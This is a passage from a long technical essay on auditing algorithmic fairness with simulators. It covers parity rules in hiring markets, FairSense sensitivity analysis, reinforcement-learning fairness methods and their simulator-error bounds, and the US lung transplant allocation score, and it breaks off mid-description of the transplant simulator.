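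The third row of the table can be worked out by hand. If 10% of employers use local parity, members of group B move to them until the competition there makes their chances no better than elsewhere. Their chances elsewhere have not changed, so the group gains nothing. Once these compliant employers have more than 20% of the jobs, group B can stop applying elsewhere. Group A still applies only elsewhere, so group B fills every job at the compliant employers, and its share of all jobs reaches 25% when a quarter of employers comply. After that, group A starts applying to them too, and the hiring rates stay equal.

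Under market-wide parity, the compliant employers can offer group B only a quarter of their jobs, so they need 80% of all jobs to supply the 20% that group B started with. This explains why 80% is the turning point, but it also implies no progress before then, as in the second row. The progress in the first row must have some other cause, which Dai and colleagues don't identify.

Local parity thus needs fewer compliant employers, but it separates the groups. Once these runs settled, the employers that hired on scores alone had no group B workers or applicants. Hiring rates were equal across the market, but workplaces were far from mixed, even though the model gives no employer or applicant a preference for segregation. A regulator who values mixed workplaces could reasonably prefer market-wide parity despite its slower progress.

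### Which statistics should an auditor use?

In the invented example with 240 jobs, an auditor who looks only at each employer's own applicants finds a hiring rate of 30% for group B and 40% for group A at both types of employer. The adverse impact ratio is therefore 0.75, below the 0.8 that sometimes serves as a first test in US discrimination cases. The compliant employers also fail this test, and the hiring rates don't reflect their effort because it attracted more applicants from group B. Comparing hires with the whole market shows the difference between the two types of employer, at 25% against 15%.

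Under local parity, an audit based on each employer's own applicants can miss the segregation. An employer that receives applications only from group A has no hiring rate for group B, so the auditor can't calculate a disparity. Dai and colleagues point to an audit that considered only the applicants received by Pymetrics, a hiring platform that uses local parity. They argue that auditors may need to examine a firm's competitors and its hiring rule, in addition to the rule's results.

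The strength of these effects depends on how readily people move between employers. In Gemalmaz and Yin's lending game, people responded mainly to their own chances, which supports the general idea. But applicants in the simulation react to their group's acceptance rates at each type of employer. Real job-seekers rarely know those rates, and they can apply to several employers at once. Employers that hire on scores alone would therefore keep getting applicants from group B, and compliance by half the market would probably achieve more than it does in the simulation. As a real example of such movement, Dai and colleagues cite a claim by Applied, a hiring platform, that fairness-conscious hiring brings in more applications from minority groups. An employer could check this by comparing its own records of who applied before and after it changed its rule.

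## FairSense: testing which assumptions drive the result

Simulators of the same decision can give different results. For example, equal opportunity widens the credit gap in one lending model and narrows it in another, partly because researchers chose different transition rules, which describe how people respond to a loan or a refusal. An auditor at a real bank usually doesn't know which rule is right. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which the auditor lists several plausible rules, simulates them all and works out which differences between them affect the groups most. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, the study of how much a model's output changes when its inputs change.

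### From a list of settings to a ranking

The auditor starts by listing the design choices that the decision-maker controls, such as the type of model or the approval threshold, and the features of the world that it doesn't control, such as how many points a default takes off a credit score. The auditor then gives each item a few possible values, and the program simulates the combinations. Five items with 2, 8, 4, 4 and 3 values give 768 combinations.

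Each combination needs several runs, because chance affects who applies and who repays. Suppose that in one run the gap between two groups' approval rates is 4 percentage points in the first round, then 6, 9 and 5. She and colleagues propose two scores:

- The average increase is the mean gap minus the first gap, or 6 − 4 = 2 points. It shows the general trend.
- The maximum increase is the largest gap minus the first gap, or 9 − 4 = 5 points. It suits an auditor who wants to rule out even one very bad period.

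The program repeats a combination until

1.96 × *s* ÷ (*m* × √*n*) < 0.05

where *n* is the number of runs so far, *m* is their mean score and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. At that point the mean is probably within 5% of the value it would reach with unlimited runs. If *m* is 4 points and *s* is 0.3, nine runs are enough. If *m* is only 0.4 and *s* is the same, the program needs 865, so it works hardest on combinations in which almost nothing happens to the gap. (Anyone using the average increase should also ignore the sign of *m*, since a negative mean would satisfy the rule at once.) The rule controls only for chance. Ten thousand runs with the wrong transition rule give a very precise wrong answer.

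In the last step, a regression predicts the score from each setting and each pair of settings, since one setting's effect may depend on another. The auditor then ranks the settings and pairs by *η*² (eta squared), the share of the variation in scores that each one explains. She et al. ignore those that explain less than 1% and call 14% or more a large effect.

These shares depend on the values the auditor listed. Suppose the score equals 2*a* + *b*, and the auditor lets both vary between 0 and 1. Then *a* explains 80% of the variation. If the auditor lets *b* vary between 0 and 3 instead, *a* explains only 31%, although the simulator has not changed. A setting can therefore look unimportant because the auditor was too confident about its value.

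A straight-line regression can also miss a setting whose effect changes direction, such as a threshold that widens the gap when it is either very low or very high. *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (2026) uses linear and tree-based models only for a first screen, then uses machine-learning models that can fit curves.

### Simulating 12 combinations instead of 1,024

Ten yes/no settings have 1,024 combinations. To save time, FairSense can simulate a "covering array", a sample of combinations in which every pair of values for any two settings appears at least once. Yining She and colleagues need only 12 combinations for this. An example in LogiGear Magazine covers every triple of values with 13 combinations.

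The technique comes from software testing, where a bug that depends on two settings may show up the first time they occur together. Estimating the size of an effect takes more data than finding a bug. Ten settings have 10 individual effects and 45 pair effects, and a regression can't separate these 55 effects using 12 results.

She and colleagues compared samples of this kind with full simulations in three studies. For lending, a sample of 33 combinations took 6 minutes instead of 2.3 hours. For opioid risk scores, they used 28 of 168 combinations, and the regression explained 98% of the variation. That figure means little, because the regression fitted about 25 coefficients to 28 results. A better test is how well the sample reproduced the full ranking of terms. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement was 0.78 for lending, 0.62 for opioids and 1 for policing, where the sample was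 a third of all combinations. Pair sampling therefore looks adequate for finding a dominant setting but less reliable for ordering the minor ones.

### Three studies

| | Lending | Opioid risk scores | Predictive policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 768 | 168 | 105 |
| Runs | 6,844 | 1,780 | 2,304 |
| Design choices varied | Bank's objective; how heavily it weighs a default | Type of model; score at which doctors hold back | None |
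| Features of the world varied | Score changes after repayment and default; how scores respond to decisions | How hospital visits and prescriptions respond | Share of incidents police discover in and outside hotspots; reach of a hotspot |
| Score: maximum increase in | Gap in approval rates, white and Black applicants | Gap in average risk score, men and women | Unevenness of hotspots across districts |
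| Top setting | Bank's objective, 77% | Type of model, 97% | Discovery outside hotspots, 69% |

In each study, between 10% and 40% of the terms passed the 1% mark. This is consistent with the "sparsity of factors" principle, described in *The future of sensitivity analysis*, that only a few of a system's inputs usually matter much.

### Why the profit-maximising bank scored better

The lending study uses the FICO data and the two banks from the ML-fairness-gym study, one profit-maximising and one bound by equal opportunity. For each bank, a default costs 3 to 10 times what a repayment earns. A repayment adds 8 to 20 points to a borrower's score, and a default subtracts 16 to 40.

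The bank's objective explained 77% of the variation, and the profit-maximising bank did better, with a score about 2.5 percentage points lower on average. The weight on defaults explained another 9%, and its interaction with the objective a further 9%. Cautious lending reduced the growth of the gap under an equal-opportunity bank but made almost no difference under a profit-maximising one.

The result depends on a score that measures the largest increase in the approval gap over its starting level. A bank whose approval rates differ by 20 points in every round scores 0. A bank whose gap grows from 5 points to 8 scores 3, so it counts as less fair although its gap is always smaller. Equal opportunity tends to raise approvals in the disadvantaged group from the start, which leaves more room for the gap to grow later. The score may also explain why the other settings hardly affected the profit-maximising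 bank. It cannot fall below zero, so if that bank's gap never rose above its starting level, the score would be zero whatever the settings. The ranking doesn't include the starting gaps, so it can't show which bank treated the groups more equally in the end.

The objective explains 77% of the variation in scores across the 768 combinations, but that variation is fairly small. Judging by the published sums of squares, the standard deviation is only about 1.4 points.

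The penalty for a default explained just 1.4%, whereas in the one-round model it determined whether lending to everyone harmed group B. That model measured average credit scores, while this ranking uses approval rates. FairSense's trade-off analysis covered both measures. It found that higher profit conflicted with limiting the growth of the credit-score gap, but found no clear conflict between profit and the approval-rate measure. An auditor who cares about both outcomes needs to rank the settings separately for each.

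### Opioid risk scores

US states run programmes that monitor prescriptions of opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction. Many of these programmes use NarxCare, software that gives each patient a risk score from 000 to 999. The concern is a feedback loop in which a patient with complicated medical needs gets a high score, a doctor prescribes too little, the patient visits more hospitals for relief, and the extra visits raise the score again.

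She et al. simulated this loop with public hospital records and a prediction method from earlier research, not with NarxCare. They compared two types of model: XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a small neural network. The average gap between men's and women's risk scores rose from 0.25% to 2.86% during the simulation. The type of model accounted for 97% of the variation, and XGBoost added roughly one percentage point to the increase. Changing the model would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, since She et al. found combinations that did nearly as well as possible on any two of their accuracy and fairness measures.

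The score at which doctors withhold a prescription was not among the top five terms, and the fifth explained only 0.3%. Doctors' decisions can still matter to patients in pain, because the study measured the gap in risk scores rather than the gap in who gets the prescriptions they need. Suppose 30% of women and 25% of men score above 0.5, and 10% of women and 9% of men score above 0.7. If doctors withhold prescriptions above 0.7 instead of 0.5, the gap in who goes without falls from 5 percentage points to 1, even if nobody's risk score changes.

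### Police who find crime where they look

In the policing study, a department sends extra officers each day to the 50 hotspots where a model predicts the most crime. The crimes are artificial and follow an earlier simulation of Bogotá. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) says that this earlier simulation used surveyed crime-reporting rates for the city's 19 districts. Police discover 80 to 100% of incidents near a hotspot and 20 to 50% elsewhere, and the model uses the discovered incidents in its later predictions.

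Suppose two places each have 100 incidents, but only one is a hotspot. If police discover 90% of incidents in the hotspot and 20% in the other place, they record 90 and 20, and the model's data show a large difference where there is none. If the lower rate is 50%, they record 50 incidents outside the hotspot instead of 20. In the simulation, raising the discovery rate outside hotspots by 10 percentage points lowered the unfairness score by about 3.5 points, while the same increase inside hotspots raised the score by about 1.3 points. Average unevenness between districts rose from 0.7% at the start to 21.5% at the end.

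She and colleagues suggest that police should send some officers to places outside the predicted hotspots, but they did not simulate such a policy. The suggestion is plausible, and an earlier mathematical analysis by Ensign and colleagues supports it. All 105 combinations use the same model and the same 50 hotspots, so they show one way of policing in different simulated worlds. She and colleagues also report a trade-off between even allocation and the number of incidents discovered, but it too comes from comparing different worlds, so a police chief can't just choose a point on it.

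Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, used 207,447 real crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol, a predictive system, with two versions of the older "hot spots" method. They varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether the data included reports from the public. Over 300 simulated days, PredPol divided police most evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods in five of eight scenarios. However, its bias grew faster, so a longer simulation might favour another method. In some scenarios, white neighbourhoods got the larger share of police. The FairSense score could not show this, because it measures how much districts differ but not which racial group gets more police.

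Changing what the model predicts can also weaken the loop. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, chose its hotspots by forecasting only serious violent crimes, because reports of these crimes depend less on whether police are nearby. The FairSense study did not include this option.

### Can an inaccurate simulator still guide design?

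The FairSense researchers acknowledge that they did not validate their simulations against the real world. A full test would mean deploying every combination of settings on real people, which they consider extremely challenging and ethically questionable. They argue that a what-if analysis can be useful without an accurate forecast. For example, if nobody knows how much a default lowers a credit score, the auditor can try several values. The uncertainty is harmless for this purpose if the results barely change, but if they change a lot, the auditor knows to measure that effect before the bank adopts the policy.

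*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, published in 1993 by the research organisation RAND, already made this distinction, separating models that predict a system's behaviour from models that help people reason about a system they don't understand well. A ranking of settings can also be right when the forecasts are wrong. If a simulator underestimates every increase in a gap by half, its forecasts are all wrong, but each setting still explains the same share of the variation.

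Other errors do change the ranking, so the auditor still needs some evidence that the simulator resembles the world. As evidence, She and colleagues point to agreement with earlier analyses. For lending, they cite Liu and colleagues' finding that an equal-opportunity rule can harm the group it is meant to help. That evidence is weak because She and colleagues took their credit data and much of their model from the same line of research. Liu and colleagues also proved only that such harm is possible, and it did not occur in their own experiment on the FICO data. Williams and Kolter used nearly the same credit data with different rules for how people change, and found that equal opportunity improved both groups in the long run. For opioid scores, She and colleagues know of no earlier study of long-term fairness to compare with.

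A more serious objection is that varying the listed settings can't reveal a mechanism that nobody listed. The lending study has no setting for people who give up applying, although differences in who applies mattered a great deal in Palit and colleagues' simulator. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) simulates crime in Bolivia and includes two mechanisms that the policing study leaves out. In that simulator, patrols can push some crime into other areas. Victims also report more crimes when they trust the police, so recorded crime can rise even when actual crime doesn't.

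A mechanism that the simulator leaves out is absent from all 768 combinations, so it can't explain any of the variation between them. A good statistical fit doesn't rule out a missing mechanism either. The lending regression explained 97% of the variation in the simulator's results, but this only measures how well the regression describes the simulator, which could still describe lending poorly. The simulator behind the US lung transplant rules also lacked a mechanism that mattered, so this problem does occur in practice.

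Hodges (1991) made a similar distinction in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*. He allowed analysts to test an argument by changing a model's parameters, but only if the model's sole flaw was that the parameter values were unknown. Otherwise, he wrote, a bad model "can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth".

The objection has some good replies, though none removes it. Once somebody suspects a mechanism, the auditor can add it to the model as a switch. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) does this for farming decisions, where switching on fertilisation activates settings for doses and dates. A lending audit could have a switch for whether refused applicants give up, and a setting for how many do. She et al. also recommend building the model with stakeholders and experts, using diagrams of what affects what. Refused applicants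 may well know why people stop applying, even if a bank's engineers don't.

After deployment, the auditor can compare real results with the simulated ones. A gap larger than any in the simulations would suggest that the simulation left something out, but a gap within the simulated range is less informative because errors may have cancelled out.

Hodges describes another use that works even when the model is known to be wrong, as long as the direction of the error is known. Suppose a lending simulator assumes that refusing applicants doesn't lower their credit scores, and a policy that refuses more of group B still widens the gap in scores. If refusal does lower scores, the real gap will widen further, so the auditor can reject the policy without knowing the size of that effect. This argument would fail if the simulator left out discouraged applicants and the auditor measured the gap in approval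 rates. That gap can shrink when refused people stop applying, so the omission might make a policy look either better or worse than it is.

A simulator used as a source of suggestions also has to be worth the time and money it takes. Hodges proposed comparing expensive combat models with his 15-year-old nephew, who could write numbers into blank charts for analysts to explain. FairSense compares well with most alternatives on this test, at least once someone has built the model. The full lending study took 2.3 hours of computing and produced a specific suggestion to examine the bank's objective before arguing about how many points a borrower loses by defaulting. A bank could follow this up by comparing the two objectives on its own applicants and recording both the initial gap and its growth.

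## Policies trained inside the simulator that judges them

In the FairSense study, people drew up the list of policies and the simulator compared them. Researchers can also use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error. The policy then learns from the same simulated population that is used to score its fairness. If the transition rule is wrong, the policy adapts to the error during training, and the fairness score contains the same error.

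### Trial and error under a limit

The two experiments described here build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. The policy is a neural network that takes an applicant's details and returns a probability of approval. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program runs the current policy in the simulator for a few thousand decisions.
2. It estimates each decision's "advantage", which is how much more total reward the decision leads to than the policy would normally earn from the same position.
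3. It adjusts the network so that decisions with a positive advantage become more likely, but keeps each adjustment small.

Left alone, this produces a profit-maximising policy. To limit disparity, Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the advantage when the gap between the groups is too large. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues use this form:

adjusted advantage = advantage − *β* × max(|gap| − *ω*/2, 0)

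Here *ω* is the largest gap allowed and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose *ω* = 0.05, *β* = 5, and approving someone from the better-off group has an advantage of 0.3 but leaves a gap of 0.125. The penalty is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and the adjusted advantage is −0.2, so training makes such approvals less likely.

The formula uses half of *ω* because the bank has to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. If the measured gap and the distortion from those predictions are each at most 0.025, the true gap is at most 0.05. Equal opportunity needs slightly stricter limits. Rateike and co-authors instead choose a fixed policy by the long-run equilibrium it leads to, assuming the transition rule is known.

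### Loans, bail and a Brazilian exam

Valdrighi and colleagues tested their algorithm, SELLF, on three simulated populations. The starting features come from real data, but the researchers assumed the transition rules.

| | Loans | Bail | Exam preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data | FICO credit scores, in ten levels | Defendants' ages and prior offences, from the COMPAS dataset | 10,000 São Paulo applicants in ENEM, Brazil's national exam |
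| Groups | Black, white | Black, white | Black or brown, white |
| What changes | A repayment raises the score one level, a default lowers it one | Reoffending on bail adds to the person's record | Being selected or passing makes a later pass more likely, ageing makes it less likely |
| Gap measured | True positive rates | Share of correct decisions | Share who would pass |

SELLF extends the penalised form of PPO with a second penalty and a model that predicts the outcomes of refused applicants. The second penalty applies when the people the bank now refuses differ greatly from those it has approved in the past, because predictions about such people are unreliable.

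The baselines were ordinary PPO, Yu and colleagues' method, ELBERT (the method from *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*) and FOCOPS, a general algorithm for learning under a constraint. The last three could measure fairness only among approved people. An "oracle" version of Yu and colleagues' method received the true gap. Each algorithm trained for 500,000 steps and then ran ten times in the same environment, starting with funds of 1,000.

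| | Loans: gap | Loans: final funds | Bail: gap | Bail: final funds | Exam: gap | Exam: final funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 1,625 | 0.09 | 999 | 0.15 | 1,220 |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.37 | 1,627 | 0.06 | 839 | 0.14 | 1,203 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 1,630 | 0.12 | 758 | 0.18 | 1,211 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 1,627 | 0.13 | 1,000 | 0.18 | 1,162 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 991 | 0.12 | 1,132 |
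| Oracle | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 920 | 0.12 | 1,069 |

In lending, the three fairness baselines did about as badly as PPO, because an equal-opportunity gap measured only among approved applicants is always zero. SELLF nearly closed the gap, but its profit was 246 instead of 625. A variant that rejected every applicant with less than a 25% chance of approval made a profit of 326 and kept the gap at 0.05.

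In the bail environment, releasing someone earned 0.1 if they did not reoffend and lost 0.9 if they did, so release had a positive expected reward only when the chance of not reoffending was above 90%. FOCOPS ended with the 1,000 it started with, evidently because it released nobody. When the researchers measured equal opportunity instead, FOCOPS again jailed everyone and got a perfect gap of zero, because it released none of the defendants in either group who would not have reoffended. Valdrighi and colleagues comment that this might not be ethical.

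No algorithm brought the exam gap down to 0.05. Students' chances of passing depended mostly on where they started and on ageing, which the policy could not change.

### Splitting a gap into its sources

The exam result raises the question of how much of a gap the decision-maker causes. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) measures how much each group's qualifications improve over a run, then splits the difference between the groups into three parts.

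Suppose two people start with a score of 600, and each loan is repaid and adds 10 points. The bank approves the person from group A in both years and the person from group B only in the second. Scores also drift for reasons unrelated to the bank. In group A, anyone who starts a year at 610 or above gains 2 points that year, while everyone in group B loses 1 point a year. After two years, the person from group A has 622 points and the person from group B has 608.

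| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect: points added by the loans themselves | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Indirect effect: change in drift because loans moved the person to a different score | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Spurious effect: change if the bank had refused everyone | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 8 | 14 |

The bank's decisions account for 12 of the 14 points. The other 2 would have appeared even without any loans, although the bank could offset them by lending more to group B.

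The experiment uses the ML-fairness-gym lending environment with drift added. One version of the algorithm, PPO-C, maximises the bank's return minus a penalty proportional to the square of the total gap. A second, PPO-Cb, also penalises the bank when people from different groups who would benefit equally from a loan have different chances of getting one. The baselines are PPO, Yu and colleagues' method, and a method that penalises the distance between the groups' score distributions.

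The first two of the three settings take repayment rates from the data of two lenders, Home Credit and Lending Club. In the third, the groups start with the same scores, but the disadvantaged group's scores are more likely to drift down.

The paper presents its results as graphs, without a table of numbers. Both new versions had smaller gaps than all the baselines in every setting. PPO-C earned the bank nearly as much as the baselines did, while the extra rule in PPO-Cb tended to reduce the return. Training changed the direct effect much more than the indirect one.

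The two versions were trained to reduce this gap, so it is unsurprising that they beat the baselines on it, as the paper acknowledges. The measure is also unusual because it uses the cube of the score. Before rescaling, a rise from 1 to 2 counts as 7, while a rise from 6 to 7 counts as 127. A bank could therefore narrow the gap a great deal by refusing a few of the advantaged group's best borrowers, without helping anyone in the other group.

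### Why the winning policy looks too good

Suppose a computer uses a simulator to compare 100 policies, each of which would really leave a gap of 10 points between two groups. The simulator's error in estimating the gap varies from policy to policy, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. The smallest simulated gap will then usually be close to zero. As with FairSense, more runs would not remove this error.

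Reinforcement learning can make a simulator's errors more harmful, because it favors policies that do well in the simulator. Suppose a simulator adds 100 points to a borrower's credit score for a repayment and subtracts 100 for a default, while the true figures are 75 and 150. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying gains 20 points on average in the simulator but loses 15 in reality. A program trained to raise group B's scores would learn to lend to these borrowers. The simulator would then show the gap between the groups closing while the loans were widening it.

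Engineers know this problem well from robotics and control. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) call it simulator exploitation in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. They point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly.

They tested this on four control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. For each task, they fitted a simulator to a million steps of data from the true environment, trained a new policy only in the simulator, and then ran it in the true environment. With a conventionally fitted simulator, the policy failed to achieve meaningful performance in three of the four tasks. The true environment was itself a physics program, so the test isolates the effect of errors in the fitted simulator.

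Neither fairness experiment includes a test like this. Valdrighi and colleagues withheld the true gap from SELLF during training and tuning, which is good practice, but they trained and tested the policies under the same transition rules. The causal study compares algorithms within each of its settings and reports no test of a policy trained in one setting and run in another. Some findings don't depend on the transition rules. For instance, the lending baselines would fail to detect the gap in any population. But SELLF's gap of 0.03 comes from one simulated bank, and a real bank using SELLF could get a very different figure.

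### How far a 1% error can spread

A standard result limits how wrong a simulator's long-run values can be, based on the total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions at each step. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if a borrower's true chance of moving up a level is 80% and the simulator uses 81%, taking the extra point from the chance of moving down, the distance is 0.01.

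Let this distance be at most *ε* for every state and decision. Rewards lie between 0 and *R*, and the simulator has them right. For a given policy, let *D* be the largest difference, over all starting states, between its simulated and real long-run values. The first reward is the same in both, so the whole difference comes from later rounds, which the discount factor *γ* scales down. There are two sources of error in those rounds:

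- The simulator may move the person to the wrong state. It misplaces at most *ε* of the probability. Any state's long-run value lies between 0 and *R* + *γR* + *γ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *γ*), so this changes the expected value by at most *εR*/(1 − *γ*).
- Even if the person is in the right state, the simulator's value for that state may be off by up to *D*.

So *D* ≤ *γ*(*εR*/(1 − *γ*) + *D*), and solving for *D* gives

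*D* ≤ *γεR*/(1 − *γ*)²

With *ε* = 0.01, *R* = 1 and *γ* = 0.95, the bound is 3.8 on a scale of 20. With *γ* = 0.99, it is 99 on a scale of 100, which rules out almost nothing. The estimated gap between two groups can be off by twice the bound, because the simulator may overrate one group and underrate the other.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the standard bound is too pessimistic. It lets the simulator misplace another 1% of the total in every round, which would add up to 200% after 200 rounds. In fact, at least 0.99*ᵗ* of the probability is still in the right place after *t* rounds. Their tighter bound is

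*R*/(1 − *γ*) − *R*/(1 − *γ*(1 − *ε*))

This gives 3.2 instead of 3.8, and 49.7 instead of 99. No smaller bound is possible, because some pairs of worlds differ by exactly this much.

Lending provides a simple example of such a pair. Suppose that everyone with access to credit gets a benefit of 1 a year. In reality, 1% of group A permanently lose access each year and nobody in group B does, but the simulator swaps the two rates. With *γ* = 0.95, group A's real value is 16.8 and group B's is 20. The simulator reverses these values, so it puts group A 3.2 ahead instead of 3.2 behind.

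This is the worst case, in which all the errors are in the same direction and their effects are permanent. If people who lost access got it back after a year, each group's value would be off by only about 0.2. But the bound holds only if the simulator is within 1% for every kind of applicant and every decision. A simulator fitted to a bank's approved loans may be that accurate on average but much less accurate for people the bank has always refused, and training can produce a policy that approves those people.

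### Using more than one simulator

One precaution is to test the finished policy in a separate simulator, built from different data and with different transition rules. The experiment by Dann and colleagues is some evidence that this would help, since the policies failed as soon as they were run outside their training simulator. But a second simulator can't expose an error it shares with the first. If neither includes applicants who give up after a refusal, the policy will pass both tests. The auditor also has to limit how often developers use the second simulator, because developers who adjust the policy after every failed test and try again are in effect training on it.

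Another option is to train the policy on many plausible simulators at once, for example using the range of settings from a FairSense analysis. The result depends on how the training combines the simulators. The three-band lending example had two possible worlds, one in which a refused applicant loses no points and one in which they lose 50.

| The bank lends to | Refusal costs 0 | Refusal costs 50 | Average | Worst case |
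|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top band | +10.5 | −29.5 | −9.5 | −29.5 |
| Top two bands | +12.75 | −12.25 | +0.25 | −12.25 |
| Everyone | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A policy trained for the best average would lend to the top two bands, while one trained for the best worst case would lend to everyone, which lowers the group's mean score in both worlds. Training for the worst case can therefore make a small harm certain to avoid the risk of a larger one. Dann and colleagues add that worst-case methods often require a known range of possible errors, which is not available when the simulator was learned from data.

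One proposed remedy is to search for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most, collect real data from the states that policy visits, and refit the simulator. Policies trained in the resulting simulators came close to the best possible performance in all four control tasks. In a separate test on a pendulum, a related version of the method raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the most sensitive states from 0.178 to 0.081, so average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a simulator is safe to train in.

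This remedy would be much harder to use in lending, because to collect data where the simulator is weakest, the bank would have to lend to the people it knows least about.

### Estimating the effect from real outcomes

A third approach uses records of what happened to real people and needs no simulator. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm, ELF, that works this way. A bank, for instance, could record each applicant's savings rate two years after its decision.

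The records come from the old policy, so ELF reweights them to estimate the effect of a new one. Suppose the old policy approved a certain type of applicant 20% of the time and the new one would approve 80%. Each approved applicant gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each refused applicant gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If approved applicants later saved 6% of their income and refused applicants saved 4%, the average savings rate was 4.4% under the old policy, and the estimate for the new one is 5.6%.

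ELF chooses a model using one part of the data and tests it on another. It returns the model only if the test shows, at a confidence level the user sets, that each group would do at least as well as a chosen standard. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in US foster care, with a model that predicts who will find a full-time job. They required that neither Black nor white youth do worse than under the existing model, with 90% confidence for each group. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that broke this rule. Methods that enforce static fairness always failed for Black youth and often failed for white youth. With 1,000 records, ELF's accuracy was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the other methods, but the difference shrank as the data grew. With 4,096 records, ELF found an acceptable model 91% of the time.

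Weber and colleagues generated the delayed effects in this test with a formula in which a positive prediction always helped. The trials therefore show that the statistics work, but not how the model would affect anyone in foster care. The rule also allows the gap to grow, as long as neither group does worse than before.

ELF's guarantee holds only if the old policy gave every applicant some chance of each decision that the new one might make. A bank with a strict cut-off at 600 has no approved borrowers at 590, so reweighting its data can't show what a loan would do for applicants with that score. The weights also multiply when a policy makes several decisions about the same person. In the example, someone approved five times in a row would count 4⁵ = 1,024 times, and a few such people would dominate the estimate. ELF avoids this by looking at one decision and one later outcome, so it doesn't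 follow a feedback loop over many rounds.

The world must also stay the same between when the records were made and when the new policy is in use. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this is a particular problem for long-term effects, because measuring a ten-year effect takes ten years.

Newer records don't necessarily solve this. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, give the example of a shop that sells out, whose records don't show whether a larger order would have sold too. Likewise, if the people a bank refuses have become better risks, recalibrating on its latest loans can miss the change. They study a randomised experiment on a sample for a fixed period as a remedy. In their simulated fleet of vending machines, this did best in most scenarios where demand had shifted at many machines and stocking mistakes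 were expensive. When mistakes were cheap, no strategy improved on the original policy by more than a few per cent.

In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues let the policy learn while it is in use. They prove that, with high probability, the total shortfall in fairness grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, so quadrupling the episodes would halve the limit on the average shortfall. The proof assumes that the population's response has a particular linear form, and the experiments use simulated populations. In a real deployment, real applicants would be subject to the policy during the early episodes, when the average shortfall can be largest.

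## US lung transplants: a simulation that missed a harmed group

The lending results so far concern simulated borrowers. In the United States, a simulator helped set the rules for allocating donated lungs to real patients. The rules took effect on 9 March 2023 and applied to everyone on the national waiting list. The simulator had projected more transplants for patients with blood type O, who make up about half of the list, but these patients got fewer in the first three months.

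The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules through committees, including one for lungs. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) keeps the national data and usually runs the simulations the committees ask for.

### A score out of 100

Under the old rules, lungs went first to suitable patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, point out that a patient 248 miles away would come ahead of a higher-priority patient at 252. The composite allocation score replaced these boundaries with a single total:

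| Part of the score | Maximum points | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over the next year without a transplant (shorter survival earns more points) | 25 | Statistical model |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | Statistical model |
| Blood type | 5 | Share of donors who are incompatible |
| Immune sensitisation | 5 | Share of donors who are incompatible |
| Height | 5 | Share of donors who are incompatible |
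| Under 18 when listed | 20 | Yes or no |
| Past living donor | 5 | Yes or no |
| Travel cost and distance from the donor | 10 | Fixed curves |

Half of the 100 points therefore come from learned models. Statisticians fitted these to past patients' records, which covered 2014 to 2018 in the version that SRTR simulated.

People chose the weights. OPTN gave biology (blood type, sensitisation and height) 15 points after several rounds of "revealed preference" analysis, which infers how much people value each factor from the choices they make. For some of the other weights, the lung committee used simulations. SRTR compared six versions of the score, which gave survival without a transplant either the same weight as survival after one or twice as much, and gave distance 10, 15 or 20 points. The committee chose equal weights and 10 points for distance, aiming to keep deaths on the waiting list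 low while getting the most survival out of each transplant.

Blood type matters because anyone can receive lungs from a type O donor, but type O patients can receive lungs only from type O donors. At the other extreme, type AB patients can receive lungs from anyone. If *p* is the share of donors who are incompatible with a patient, the score gave

blood type points = 5 × (100^*p* − 1) ÷ 99

Type O patients have a *p* of 0.50 and get 0.455 points, while type A patients have a *p* of 0.14 and get 0.0455. The curve is steep because the committee also used it for sensitisation and height, and wanted to save most of the points for people who can accept very few donors. A type O patient therefore led an otherwise identical type A patient by only 0.41 points out of 100.

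### From donor to transplant in the simulator

The Thoracic Simulated Allocation Model (TSAM) replays real records under different rules. For the 2021 runs, SRTR used everyone who was on the waiting list on 1 January 2018 or joined it in the next two years. A run goes like this:

1. **Arrivals.** Patients join the list and donors appear, as they did in the historical data.
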